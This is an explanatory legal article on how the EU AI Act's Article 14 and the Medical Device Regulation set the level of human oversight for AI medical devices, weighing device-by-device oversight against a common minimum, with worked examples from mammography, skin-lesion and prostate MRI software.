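# Human oversight of AI medical devices: why the level required depends on intended purpose and users

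## What Article 14 and medical device law require

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist and an app that advises patients whether to see a doctor based on their symptoms can both be medical devices and high-risk AI systems under EU law. If so, each manufacturer must ensure that a person can oversee the software while it is running. The radiologist has years of training, can examine the same image, and can dismiss a mark that is plainly a harmless cyst. The patient has only the symptoms and the app's answer, and turned to the app because they could not judge the symptoms alone.

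Two sets of EU rules apply to AI medical devices. The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689), in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its Article 14 covers human oversight, the arrangements that let a person understand, monitor, disregard, override or stop an AI system while it is in use. The devices also fall under the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745, the MDR) or, for tests on samples such as blood and tissue, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (2017/746, the IVDR). The MDR has no human oversight requirement of its own, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices* (2026). Article 14 is therefore a new duty for device makers.

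Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if a notified body (an independent organisation officially designated to assess devices before sale) must assess the product. Under Article 113, Article 14's duties do not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028.

Neither Article 14 nor medical device law specifies a level of oversight, meaning who checks which outputs, when, and with what power to change them. Article 14 sets a standard for determining that level, and much of the information needed to apply it comes from the manufacturer's description of the device's intended purpose and users.

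### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, to design and build a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively during use. Testing before sale, however thorough, does not meet this duty. Paragraph 1 does not require a person to look at every output before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, but the article has no equivalent rule for medical devices. Whether a hospital complies when a radiologist reviews only a sample of the software's outputs depends on the rest of the article.

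Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so a check that catches nothing does little for compliance. This applies particularly to risks that persist after the manufacturer has met the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. In practice, the manufacturer has to work out what can still go wrong with a well-built device and what a person could do about it. For the mammography software, the remaining risk might be a tumour in dense tissue that the software leaves unmarked. For the symptom software, it might be false reassurance.

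The aim also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 of the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a radiologist at the end of a long list might look only where the software has put a mark, although its maker sells it as a second check. A parent might enter a toddler's symptoms into software meant for adults. Both kinds of misuse are easy to predict. Forbidding them in the manual would probably not be enough, because the oversight measures have to address the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of correct use.

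Paragraph 3 comes closest to specifying how much oversight a device needs. It requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. The AI Act and the MDR both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The Act refers to "varying levels of autonomy" in its definition of an AI system but provides no scale for measuring them. Context of use is also undefined, although it clearly includes the setting and the people involved.

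For both products, the three factors point to different levels of oversight. The mammography software has little autonomy, since its marks change nothing until a radiologist acts on them, but a missed cancer is a severe harm. The symptom software also has little formal autonomy, because the patient can ignore its advice. But no professional reviews that advice before the patient decides to stay at home, and this context arguably matters more than anything in the software itself. The Act has no formula for weighing one factor against another.

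Greater risk does not always call for giving the overseer more power to intervene. MDCG (2025), a joint FAQ by the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of member-state representatives, and the Artificial Intelligence Board, explains how device law and the AI Act fit together. It is not legally binding, but it gives the example of a surgical robot. A healthcare professional oversees the operation and can override the robot to varying degrees, but the software should not allow intervention in critical parts of a highly autonomous operation if intervening would put the patient at risk.

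Paragraph 3 sorts oversight measures by who carries them out. The manufacturer builds some into the device, where technically feasible, and identifies others for the deployer (roughly, the hospital or practice that uses the system) to put in place. It can rely on either type or both, but must identify all of them before the device goes on sale. For the mammography software, a button that hides the marks would be a built-in measure, and a rule that radiologists record their own finding before they open the marks would be one for the hospital. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that the drafters expected built-in measures to include operating limits that the system cannot override and mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". In the symptom software, one such limit would be a fixed rule that sends anyone reporting crushing chest pain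 to emergency care, whatever the model's output.

Paragraph 4 requires the manufacturer to supply the system in a way that gives the people in charge of oversight five abilities. The table lists these abilities with examples for the two products. The examples are illustrative and do not come from the Act.

| Ability under Article 14(4) | Radiologist with mammography software | Patient with symptom software |
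|---|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for faults | Knows that the software misses more in dense tissue; notices if marks become rare after an update | Can learn that the software has no access to an examination or test results; sees too few cases to notice a fault |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny | Receives training, and an interface that prompts an independent look | Receives a warning that the advice may be wrong, with little to set against it |
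| Interpret the output correctly | Reads a score or a shaded region in light of the whole image | Needs advice in plain words, with a time limit for seeking care |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Dismisses the mark and writes the report accordingly | Sees a doctor anyway |
| Intervene in the operation, or stop it safely | Switches the marks off | Closes the software |

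The last ability, which the Act illustrates with a "stop" button, matters much less for software that returns a single answer than for an infusion pump or a surgical robot. The Act requires that overseers have the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", which can be read in two ways. On the narrower reading, every high-risk device must support all five, and only the degree varies. On the wider reading, a manufacturer may leave out an ability where it serves no purpose or would do harm. Stopping a surgical robot could do harm at particular moments in an operation, which favours the wider reading at least for those moments. The text does not settle the matter, so a manufacturer that leaves out an ability altogether would be wise to record why.

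Paragraph 4 also says the overseer must be "enabled" to do these things, so the device must make them possible, but there is no guarantee that anyone will do them. For automation bias, the paragraph requires only that overseers can remain aware of the tendency. It specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, as both products here do. When *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) appeared, there was no settled way to test whether a device meets the paragraph, and standards bodies were still developing the norms.

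### How the duty passes from manufacturer to hospital

Article 9, on risk management, comes closer than Article 14 to stating how much knowledge a manufacturer may assume the overseer has. To reduce risks that arise from use, the manufacturer must consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will presumably use the system. A manufacturer can assume that breast radiologists know what a calcification looks like, but it cannot assume the same fluency in family doctors, so a device sold to them may need more of the oversight built into it.

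Article 9 also ranks the measures. The manufacturer must first design a risk out as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for what remains, and then provide information and, where appropriate, training. The MDCG treats human oversight as a risk management measure and applies a similar order of priority to it. Suppose the mammography software often mistakes surgical clips for calcifications. If the manufacturer could retrain the model to tell them apart, it should do that before asking radiologists to watch for clips. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The manufacturer must also consider whether the device is likely to harm people under 18 and, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups, which matters far more for symptom software than for a tool for specialists. Article 9 lets manufacturers combine its risk management process with the one they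 already run under the MDR.

Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the system's intended purpose, the level of accuracy deployers can expect, the known circumstances that may create risks, and the human oversight measures, including any technical aids for interpreting outputs. Where appropriate, they must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people. For example, a radiology department told that sensitivity is lower in women with dense breasts knows which scans are worth a second look. It would have to guess if the instructions only called for review by a qualified professional.

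Article 26 places the remaining duties on the deployer, which must use the system according to its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them as needed. A junior doctor may be competent to recognise that a mark is wrong but lack the authority to overrule it in a department whose protocol treats every mark as a reason for recall. Under Article 26, the hospital would then have to change the protocol or assign oversight to someone who has that authority.

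The hospital must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. Within these limits, the hospital may organise its own staff and resources to carry out the measures the manufacturer has indicated.

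How much competence is "necessary" depends on the device, and the Act has no test for it. Recital 91 mentions an adequate level of AI literacy. The Act's general literacy duty is a weak guide, because the amended Article 4 requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 is stricter for the people who oversee high-risk systems, since someone without the necessary competence should not have the role. Hospitals may struggle to meet this requirement, and the law firm Taylor Wessing doubts that clinics and hospitals will have the capability or resources to meet all of the Act's requirements. It advises manufacturers to help their customers meet them.

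### Intended purpose, users and lay persons

Every step so far depends on the intended purpose, which both laws define by the manufacturer's own statements. Under the MDR, it is the use for which a device is intended according to the label, the instructions for use, the promotional or sales material and the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the clinical data on the device). The AI Act's definition uses much the same material, plus the technical documentation, and expressly includes the specific context and conditions of use. A manufacturer that writes "for use by radiologists in hospital screening programmes" has therefore described part of the context that Article 14 refers to.

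Small changes in the wording of an intended purpose can greatly change the level of oversight required. One company might offer a model that "assists radiologists in reading screening mammograms", while another might offer the same model to "identify mammograms that need no reading by a radiologist". In the second case nobody looks at the images the model clears, so oversight has to take some other form, such as audits of cleared cases or a threshold that clears only the safest ones. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that intended purpose plays an important role in assessing compliance with the high-risk requirements, including Article 14. These guidelines are not binding, and they cover which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

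A manufacturer cannot state one intended purpose and market the device for another. Article 7 of the MDR prohibits labels and advertising that suggest uses beyond the intended purpose for which the device went through its conformity assessment. Similarly, under the Commission's draft on classification, a provider cannot rely on a clause in its terms of service that excludes high-risk uses if its examples and product positioning promote them. Software labelled "for healthcare professionals only" but advertised to parents would face problems under both.

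The MDR defines a user as "any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device", and a lay person as someone without "formal education in a relevant field of healthcare or medical discipline". These categories are broad. A consultant radiologist, a family doctor and a nurse all count as healthcare professionals, although their chances of spotting a wrongly placed mark on a mammogram differ greatly. A patient who has managed diabetes for thirty years counts as a lay person, and so does someone diagnosed last week.

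Finer distinctions have to come from elsewhere. The manufacturer can name its intended users, a term the MDR uses but does not define. National law may reserve certain devices for certain professionals or require a prescription, and the MDR does not affect such rules. Usability requirements also help because, according to the MDCG, manufacturers must reduce the risk of use errors with particular regard to the user's knowledge and consider whether training might be appropriate. Article 9 of the AI Act refers instead to the knowledge that can be expected of the deployer. It is odd to estimate the knowledge of a hospital with four thousand employees, so the MDR's focus on the person using the device is more useful.

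### Why the patient at home is not a deployer

The MDCG states that a "deployer" under the AI Act is not equivalent to a "user" under the MDR. A deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its authority, except "in the course of a personal non-professional activity", whereas a user is anyone who operates the device, in any capacity.

In the mammography case, the hospital is usually the deployer, with the duties under Article 26, and the radiologist it employs is the user. The hospital will normally assign oversight to that radiologist. A radiologist who runs a private practice is both deployer and user. The woman having the mammogram is neither, although she has the most to lose from an error. Recital 13 acknowledges that an AI system may affect people other than the deployer.

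The patient using the symptom software is a lay user under the MDR. They are not a deployer under the AI Act, because looking after one's own health is a personal activity. The same applies to a daughter who enters her father's symptoms for him. This spares private individuals from duties they could hardly meet, such as keeping logs for six months. It also means that when a patient downloads the software independently, nobody has a duty under Article 26 to assign a competent overseer, monitor how the software performs across many cases, or suspend its use when something goes wrong.

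The manufacturer's duties remain when someone uses a device for personal purposes. The European Commission notes in its draft guidelines that consumer products can be high-risk if they meet the same conditions as professional ones. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on separate draft guidelines about the Act's transparency rules, reports that the exclusion for personal use removes only deployers' obligations. The same should be true under Article 14, because the exclusion is in the definition of a deployer and not in that of a provider.

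But the wording of Article 14 fits home use poorly. There is no deployer at home to implement the measures assigned to deployers, so only the measures built into the device remain. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be supplied "to the deployer" in a way that enables the people "to whom human oversight is assigned" to oversee it, but at home nobody assigns that role. Article 13 has a similar gap because it requires instructions that deployers can understand. The MDR partly fills this gap by requiring the label to be clearly comprehensible to "the intended user or patient". A cautious manufacturer would probably treat the patient as the overseer anyway and design the device so that a lay person can exercise the five abilities, while relying on the patient as little as possible to catch errors.

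Oversight then depends largely on how the software reaches the patient. Taylor Wessing reads the definition of deployer as covering hospitals that give patients access to a device as well as those that use one on them. If that is right, a hospital that gives patients the symptom software at discharge is a deployer, and has to find competent staff to oversee it and monitor its performance. A patient who downloads the same software independently has only the manufacturer's built-in measures and their own judgement.

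## The case for setting oversight device by device

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight measures that match the risks, autonomy and context of use of each high-risk AI system. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review that draws on Romanian practice, says the Act demands close and permanent human supervision of AI in medicine, including the checking and correction of results, and rules out autonomous systems for now, but Article 14 contains no such wording. A single level of oversight would be easy to write down and inspect. However, medical devices differ so much in risk, autonomy and context of use that any fixed level would be unworkable for some and useless for others.

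### What purpose and users determine

The intended purpose determines what an error does to the patient. Device software often causes harm by giving incorrect information, which can lead to incorrect follow-up actions. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) makes this point in summarising draft guidance by medical device regulators, and notes that the potential harm may depend largely on the specific intended use. Suppose software measures a lung nodule at 5 millimetres when it is 9. A radiologist comparing the scan with last year's will probably notice the discrepancy, and the error does little harm. If a clinic uses the same figure to decide who needs no further scan, a growing cancer may go unmonitored for a year or more.

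The purpose also determines how long anyone has to find an error. A pathologist can return to a doubtful slide the next morning. When software adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes, the user may be asleep and has no real chance to approve each dose. Requiring a person to confirm every output would make the pump useless at night, when some patients need it most. Oversight therefore has to consist of dose limits, a way to switch to manual dosing, and alarms. Annex I of the MDR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), already requires such alarms on devices for monitoring a patient's clinical parameters, to alert the user to situations that could lead to death or severe deterioration.

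An error is easier to catch when the user has other information about the patient. If software reports a heart attack from the ECG of a healthy 20-year-old who came for a sports certificate, the cardiologist has good reason to doubt it and can order a blood test. In a screening programme, the user often has little information besides the image, so a wrong all-clear is hard to distinguish from a correct one.

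Whether anyone could notice the error then depends on the users. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, argues that clinicians cannot meaningfully supervise a system if they lack the knowledge, authority, time, information or independence to challenge its output. A nurse on night duty may know enough to doubt a sepsis alert but not have the ten minutes needed to check it. A lay user usually lacks the knowledge to question a device's output. Requiring either of them to review the output would create a record of oversight but provide very little protection.

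The same software can have different purposes and users. Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, describe one large language model set up in two ways. As a documentation assistant, it drafts notes and letters, and a clinician reviews each text before it enters the record. This version is unlikely to be a medical device. As a patient-facing assistant, it assesses symptoms and gives advice. Oversight then consists of procedures for escalation and for uncertain cases, and patients are told that they are dealing with an AI system. Khan and Saeed constructed both cases to illustrate a compliance method, so the cases are not evidence of how such products perform. They do suggest that an inspector would struggle to set the right level of oversight by examining the model alone.

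### The joint guidance and the surgical robot

The MDCG takes the same approach in questions 18 and 19 of its joint FAQ, MDCG 2025-6. Question 18 covers the human oversight that the MDR, the IVDR and the AI Act require. According to the answer, which repeats the standard in Article 14, a manufacturer should build in operating constraints that the system cannot override, responsiveness to the human operator, and room for human intervention in critical decisions. The manufacturer will also need to define and document the oversight mechanisms clearly and supply suitable instructions.

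In its answer to Question 19, the MDCG says that oversight can count as an ordinary risk management measure, such as a "stop" button. The manufacturer therefore has to determine in its own risk assessment what level of oversight is necessary and appropriate for the risk. For example, a surgical robot's design should not allow intervention at moments when intervening would put the patient at risk.

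The two answers, a call for intervention in critical decisions and a warning against it in critical parts of surgery, are compatible if deciding on a step is separate from carrying it out. For example, if the robot is about to seal and cut an artery, the surgeon should be able to refuse until the instrument closes. Stopping once the cut has begun could leave the vessel open. Article 14 refers to a procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state", which here might mean that when the surgeon presses "stop", the robot finishes the seal and then withdraws the instrument.

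The right level of oversight therefore changes during a single operation, and someone has to go through the operation step by step to find it. Surgeons need to be able to intervene during most of the procedure, but for a few seconds it would be dangerous to let them stop the robot instantly. The MDCG does not explain how to do this analysis for other devices, but device law already gives manufacturers most of a method.

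### How a manufacturer derives the level

Suppose a company has trained a model to check photographs of skin lesions for possible cancer. The company has not yet decided whether to sell it to dermatologists, family doctors or the public.

Setting oversight for a device begins with a written statement of its purpose and users. Khan and Saeed recommend that it cover the medical purpose, target users, patient population, setting, input data, type of output, degree of automation, expected user actions and known limitations. The expected user actions are especially important for oversight and easy to leave vague. "Supports the assessment of skin lesions" does not specify whether a doctor ever sees the lesions that the software clears. "Advises family doctors which lesions to refer, after they have examined the patient" makes clear that a doctor does, and gives the company a claim it can test.

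Next, the manufacturer lists the hazards. Guidance from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, IMDRF (2025), follows the same order, with the statement of intended use and a description of the software coming before hazard identification and risk estimation. For the skin software, the model might miss a melanoma on dark skin, or the user might photograph the wrong mole or ignore a correct alarm. For each hazard, the manufacturer has to ask who could intervene before the patient is harmed, and with what information. A standard list can't replace this work. The professional body RAPS (2025) reports that the final guidance warns against using its considerations as a checklist and reminds manufacturers to revisit the risks as they update their software.

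The manufacturer then controls each risk in the order that Annex I prescribes, which closely matches Article 9 of the AI Act: safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information and, where appropriate, training. To deal with blurred photographs, for example, the manufacturer could make the software refuse them, display a warning next to the result, or advise users in the manual to find good light. It cannot choose the manual just because that costs least. Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Software that refused half of all photographs would rarely give a wrong answer, but it would be of little use.

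Human oversight can be applied at any of these levels. A screen that withholds the software's result until the doctor has entered an opinion is part of the design. A feature that requests a second opinion whenever a doctor dismisses an alarm is a protective measure. A sentence in the manual telling doctors to use their clinical judgement is only information, which is the last resort. An instruction that "a qualified professional must review all results" is therefore a poor way to address a hazard that the company could have reduced in the software.

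#### Use error and lay users in Annex I

Annex I has a separate requirement on use error, meaning mistakes in operating the device or acting on its output. The manufacturer must reduce as far as possible the risks from the device's ergonomics and the environment of use. It must also consider the intended users' technical knowledge, experience, education and training and, where applicable, their medical and physical conditions. These conditions matter for skin software because many people at high risk of skin cancer are old, and some have poor eyesight or cannot photograph their own backs. For software on mobile devices, the design must also take account of the screen's size and contrast and of varying light and noise. A user might miss a pale amber warning on a phone in the sun even if it would be obvious on a clinic monitor.

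Devices that the manufacturer intends for lay persons must meet stricter requirements. They must perform appropriately given the skills and means available to lay persons, and given the variation in technique and surroundings that the manufacturer can reasonably anticipate. The instructions must be easy to understand and apply. The design must reduce as far as possible the risk that users mishandle the device or, if applicable, misinterpret its results. Where appropriate, the device must also include a way for users to verify, at the time of use, that it will work as intended, and must warn them if it has failed to produce a valid result.

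For the skin software, the user might photograph a printed colour card to check the camera, and the software might prompt for a new picture if the first is too dark. These measures are useful, but they catch only faults that the software can detect. If the photograph is sharp but the model misclassifies a melanoma, the lay person receives a result that looks valid and has nothing to check it against. The manufacturer has to address that error in the design or route the case to someone who can judge it.

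#### Testing with real users, and the instructions

None of this shows whether the chosen oversight works. Article 9 of the AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance and suited to the intended purpose. The MDCG adds that the Act requires validation of human oversight as well as accuracy and robustness. Testing the model on stored images cannot validate human oversight. A more informative study would give the software to people from the intended user group, include cases it gets wrong, and count how many of those errors they correct.

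The main drawback of setting oversight device by device is that it requires such studies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes a choice between simple checklists, which may be ineffective, and empirical tests in diverse settings, which take a lot of resources. A company that wants to sell the skin software to dermatologists, family doctors and the public would need to test it with each group, because good results with dermatologists are almost no guide to how well a retired teacher would use it on a phone.

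The manufacturer writes the instructions for use last. They must include the oversight measures and accuracy figures that the AI Act requires. Annex I also requires them to specify clearly the intended users, any special training or qualifications those users need, and the remaining risks, in terms the users readily understand. If the tests have gone badly, the manufacturer has to return to the design or change the intended users, because adding a warning is rarely enough.

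### A worked example with skin lesions

An invented example shows how much the choice of users can matter. The software examines 10,000 skin lesions, of which 2%, or 200, are malignant. Its sensitivity, the share of cancers that it flags, is 95%. It therefore flags 190 cancers and misses 10. A user then reviews the results. Let *c* be the share of the software's misses that the user catches, and *w* the share of its correct alarms that the user wrongly dismisses. The number of cancers that both together miss is:

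10(1 − *c*) + 190*w*

The table applies this to three groups of users. The values of *c* and *w* are invented too, and a real manufacturer would have to measure them.

| Users | *c* | *w* | Software's misses that nobody catches | Correct alarms that users dismiss | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 0.6 | 0.01 | 4 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Family doctors | 0.2 | 0.03 | 8 | 5.7 | 13.7 |
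| Lay users | 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 19 | 29 |

If everyone followed the software, 10 cancers would go undetected. If a human reviews every result, the number depends on who that human is. Dermatologists reduce it to about 6. Family doctors raise it to about 14, although they catch a fifth of the software's misses, and lay users raise it to nearly 30.

Review reduces the number of missed cancers only if 10*c* is greater than 190*w*, so *c* has to be more than 19 times *w*. The threshold is 19 because the software detects 19 cancers for every one it misses, and the user could wrongly overrule it on any of those 19. The ratio of *c* to *w* is 60 for dermatologists and just under 7 for family doctors.

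For software with sensitivity *s*, the break-even condition is:

*c* / *w* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

The better the software, the harder it is for a reviewer to improve on it. At a sensitivity of 90%, *c* would need to be more than 9 times *w* for review to help. At 99%, it would need to be more than 99 times *w*. Even these dermatologists would then do more harm than good. The family doctors would be a useful check on software with a sensitivity below about 87%. So even for one group of users, the right level of oversight depends on the device.

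The formula leaves out false alarms, which are the main reason to let people dismiss the software's flags. If the software also flagged 20% of the 9,800 harmless lesions, there would be 1,960 false alarms, or about ten for every cancer it found. A family doctor who correctly dismissed most of them would spare many people a biopsy, and a health service might accept a few more missed cancers in return. The formula also treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but in practice they would change with the interface, the workload and how often the software is wrong. The manufacturer can therefore try to improve them, in different ways for each group.

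Dermatologists can catch the software's misses only if they look at the lesions it has cleared. An interface that showed them only alarms would reduce *c* to zero and raise the total from 5.9 to 11.9, which is worse than having no review. The manufacturer should therefore present every lesion, and preferably record the dermatologist's opinion before revealing the software's. With the 20% false-alarm rate, dermatologists would have to look at about 7,850 cleared lesions to find six more cancers. A clinic would need to know about that workload before buying the product.

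Family doctors would have to catch 57% of the software's misses instead of 20%, or wrongly dismiss about 1% of its correct alarms instead of 3%, for their review to break even. Training is unlikely to turn them into dermatologists, so reducing dismissals looks more promising. The software could send every dismissed alarm to a dermatologist for a second opinion. The dermatologist would have to identify about two in three of the wrongly dismissed cancers for the review to break even, and identifying all of them would reduce the number of missed cancers to 8. Preventing family doctors from dismissing alarms would have the same effect in theory, but it would send every false alarm to a specialist, and under Article 14 overseers should be able to disregard or override an output where appropriate and proportionate.

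**Lay users.** In 19 of the 29 missed cancers, the software correctly warned the user, who did not act. If a tenth of users ignored their alarms, even a perfect model would leave 20 cancers undetected, whereas halving that share (*w*) with the existing model would leave 19.5. The company would therefore gain slightly more by getting users to follow up alarms than by perfecting its algorithm. It could let them book an appointment in the app, send reminders, and state plainly how soon they should see a doctor. For the 10 cancers that the model misses, it could lower the alarm threshold, pass uncertain photographs to a clinician, and avoid wording that sounds like an all-clear. If testing showed that the remaining risk was still unacceptable, adding a longer disclaimer would not be enough under Annex I to let the company sell the software to the public.

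### Prostate MRI: oversight without reading every scan

In *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (software as a medical device), Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to a case study of a more realistic device. The software uses MRI scans and clinical data to estimate whether a man has clinically significant prostate cancer. Radiologists read the scan if the software finds cancer likely or rules it out with low confidence. When the software rules cancer out with high confidence, its output is the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. The paper calls this arrangement semi-autonomous.

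Requiring an expert to review every case would defeat the purpose of the software, which is to save radiologists' time. Shojaei and colleagues cite a 12.5% reduction in workload from filtering out straightforward negative cases. They note that human oversight under the AI Act could mean verifying individual outputs or checking that the whole system works properly, and they propose matching the intensity of oversight to the intended autonomy. They think routine review of every output may be unnecessary if safeguards are in place and the software has proved that it can rule out cancer, particularly if its sensitivity and negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct) are comparable to those of expert radiologists.

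As a first safeguard, the software sends uncertain cases to a radiologist. Staff can do the same if the image is poor or the output does not seem to fit the scan, and they record why. Radiologists periodically check a random sample, such as a fixed proportion, of the scans that nobody has read, and they help review discrepancies. MRI operators flag artefacts and departures from the protocol. Urologists and pathologists report findings that contradict the software. If missed cancers are more common with a particular scanner setting, the hospital may have to stop using the automatic rule-out for those scans until the manufacturer corrects the fault.

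The random sample would be a weak check by itself. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the software clears 1,000 men in a year and 10 of them have significant cancer. If radiologists reread 5% of the cleared scans, there is about a 60% chance that the sample will miss all 10. Feedback from urology and pathology should reveal more of them, but possibly years later. The case for leaving these scans unread therefore rests mainly on good evidence of performance before sale and on a cautious threshold. Shojaei and colleagues consider it no safer to rely on doctors' vigilance instead, and warn that attention can erode under productivity pressure and routine use.

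Their study is a legal analysis and collected no data from patients, so it cannot show that this form of oversight is safe. They also say that applying its findings to other products, including software that only assists radiologists in detecting prostate cancer, would need further study. This caution fits the case for setting oversight device by device, since devices used for the same disease and the same scans may need different oversight. They still ask regulators for clearer guidance, including minimum oversight actions and thresholds for escalation, so that each manufacturer and hospital does not have to work everything out alone.

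### Could manufacturers narrow the purpose to lighten their duties?

One objection to basing oversight on a device's stated purpose and users is that the manufacturer writes that statement, so it can limit its own duties. The company with the skin software could state that it is for dermatologists only, skip the expensive redesign for family doctors, and still sell it to any practice that asks. It could also describe the output as "for information only" and leave the responsibility with whoever reads it.

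Narrowing the intended purpose is sometimes right. A company that has hardly any photographs of lesions on the soles of the feet should exclude those lesions from its software's intended purpose, and the software will be safer if users respect that limit. The objection applies when the stated purpose narrows but the use stays the same.

The law addresses this problem mainly through its rules on foreseeable misuse. Article 14 requires oversight measures to address such misuse, and Article 13 requires the instructions to describe any known or foreseeable misuse that may create risks. Annex I of the MDR requires manufacturers to evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse and eliminate or control them. If family doctors are likely to buy the skin software, the company must plan for them even though the label says "dermatologists". It might ask for proof of specialist registration before activating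 an account, or build in the second opinion on dismissed alarms anyway.

Article 9 of the AI Act is less clear about foreseeable misuse. It requires manufacturers to estimate the risks, but its clause on adopting measures refers only to the risks of intended use. An argument that manufacturers need only assess misuse would probably fail, because a later paragraph of Article 9 calls for the reduction of all the risks they have evaluated, and the MDR applies to the same device in any case. More significantly, Article 9 covers only risks that manufacturers can reasonably mitigate through design, development or adequate technical information.

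A manufacturer that describes the use correctly but plays down the device's influence is harder to deal with. Khan and Saeed discuss software that moves head CT scans with suspected bleeding to the front of a radiologist's worklist. Its manufacturer calls it a workflow tool because it makes no diagnosis and a radiologist still reads every scan. But moving some scans forward pushes others back, and a patient whose bleed the software has missed may wait longer for treatment. Radiologists may also come to assume that unflagged scans are not urgent.

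Khan and Saeed prefer a functional reading of whether such software is a medical device, which considers its actual capacity to influence decisions about individual patients as well as the manufacturer's declared purpose. On what they call a formalist reading, the declared purpose alone decides. They limit the functional reading to software that processes data about an individual patient and whose influence is reasonably foreseeable in the intended setting. This is their interpretation and not settled law. They acknowledge that the EU Court of Justice treated intended purpose as the decisive criterion in *SNITEM*, a 2017 judgment on prescribing software, which gives manufacturers some support for the formalist view.

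Their argument is about whether the software is a device and which class it belongs to. It is stronger when applied to oversight, because Article 14 refers to the context of use and to predictable behaviour outside the intended purpose, so a disclaimer cannot determine how much oversight is needed. The worklist software would need some protection for unflagged scans, such as a maximum waiting time after which they move up the list automatically.

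Enforcement is the weaker point. Before a device is on sale, the manufacturer's own predictions are often the main evidence of how people will use it. The notified body may not examine those predictions for every product. The MDCG confirms that the existing sampling rules still apply, so in the middle device classes notified bodies assess the technical documentation of representative devices rather than of each one. The evidence improves after launch, and Annex I requires manufacturers to update their risk assessment with what they learn from the market and, if necessary, change their control measures. If accounts show that a third of the users of "dermatologists only" software are family doctors, the company can no longer treat that use as unforeseeable.

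## The case for a common minimum of oversight

When a manufacturer sets the oversight for each device, it bases the level on a purpose and a group of users that it has chosen itself. Supporters of a common minimum want some duties to apply whatever purpose and users the manufacturer has specified. The minimum could be as low as requiring a named person who can override the device and stop it safely. The most demanding version in the current debate would require a doctor to review every output. Under either version, manufacturers could still add more oversight for riskier devices.

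### Patients, manufacturers and hospitals

Patients rarely choose the software that reads their scans, and hardly any will have seen its intended purpose. Their rights are the same whether their hospital bought a cheap triage tool or a better one. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a briefing by three legal scholars, argues that device law concentrates on safety and performance, while the AI Act adds a fundamental rights perspective and addresses problems such as unequal outcomes across patient groups. Software that performs well on average can still fail repeatedly for a minority of patients, who need someone able to question the result.

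Equal rights do not require identical procedures. A dental injection and a heart operation need different monitoring, and nobody thinks the dental patient has fewer rights. The argument from equal rights supports a minimum that every patient can count on, such as a person with the power to correct an output and a way to reach them, but it does not show that this person must check every result before it is used.

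The commercial argument is stronger. Hospitals buy AI partly to save staff time, so if one company's instructions call for an independent reading of every scan and a rival's call only for a glance at the result, the rival's product looks cheaper to run. A vague legal standard does little to stop this. Markus Langer, Veronika Lazar and Kevin Baum warn in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that without concrete, testable standards, virtually any implementation could count as compliant. After an accident, a company could defend whatever oversight it had used as the best possible option. A common minimum would at least limit how far companies could undercut one another by requiring less oversight.

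Hospitals have a practical reason to want common rules. More than 200 certified AI applications for medical imaging were already available in Europe when *Guiding AI in radiology* (Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2025) set out the European Society of Radiology's position. A department using fifteen of them could end up with fifteen different rules on who may override a result and what to record, and a locum on a night shift will not remember them all. Health Action International adds that without clear duties on hospitals, clinicians lack guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. Developers also benefit from common rules. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) describes the AI Act's requirements as a coherent framework for transparency, monitoring and oversight across high-risk AI. Common rules are much better suited to recording overrides and reporting faults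 than to deciding how long to look at an image.

### The one level that Article 14 fixes

Article 14 does contain one fixed level of oversight. Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, staff cannot turn the visitor away after only one guard has confirmed the match.

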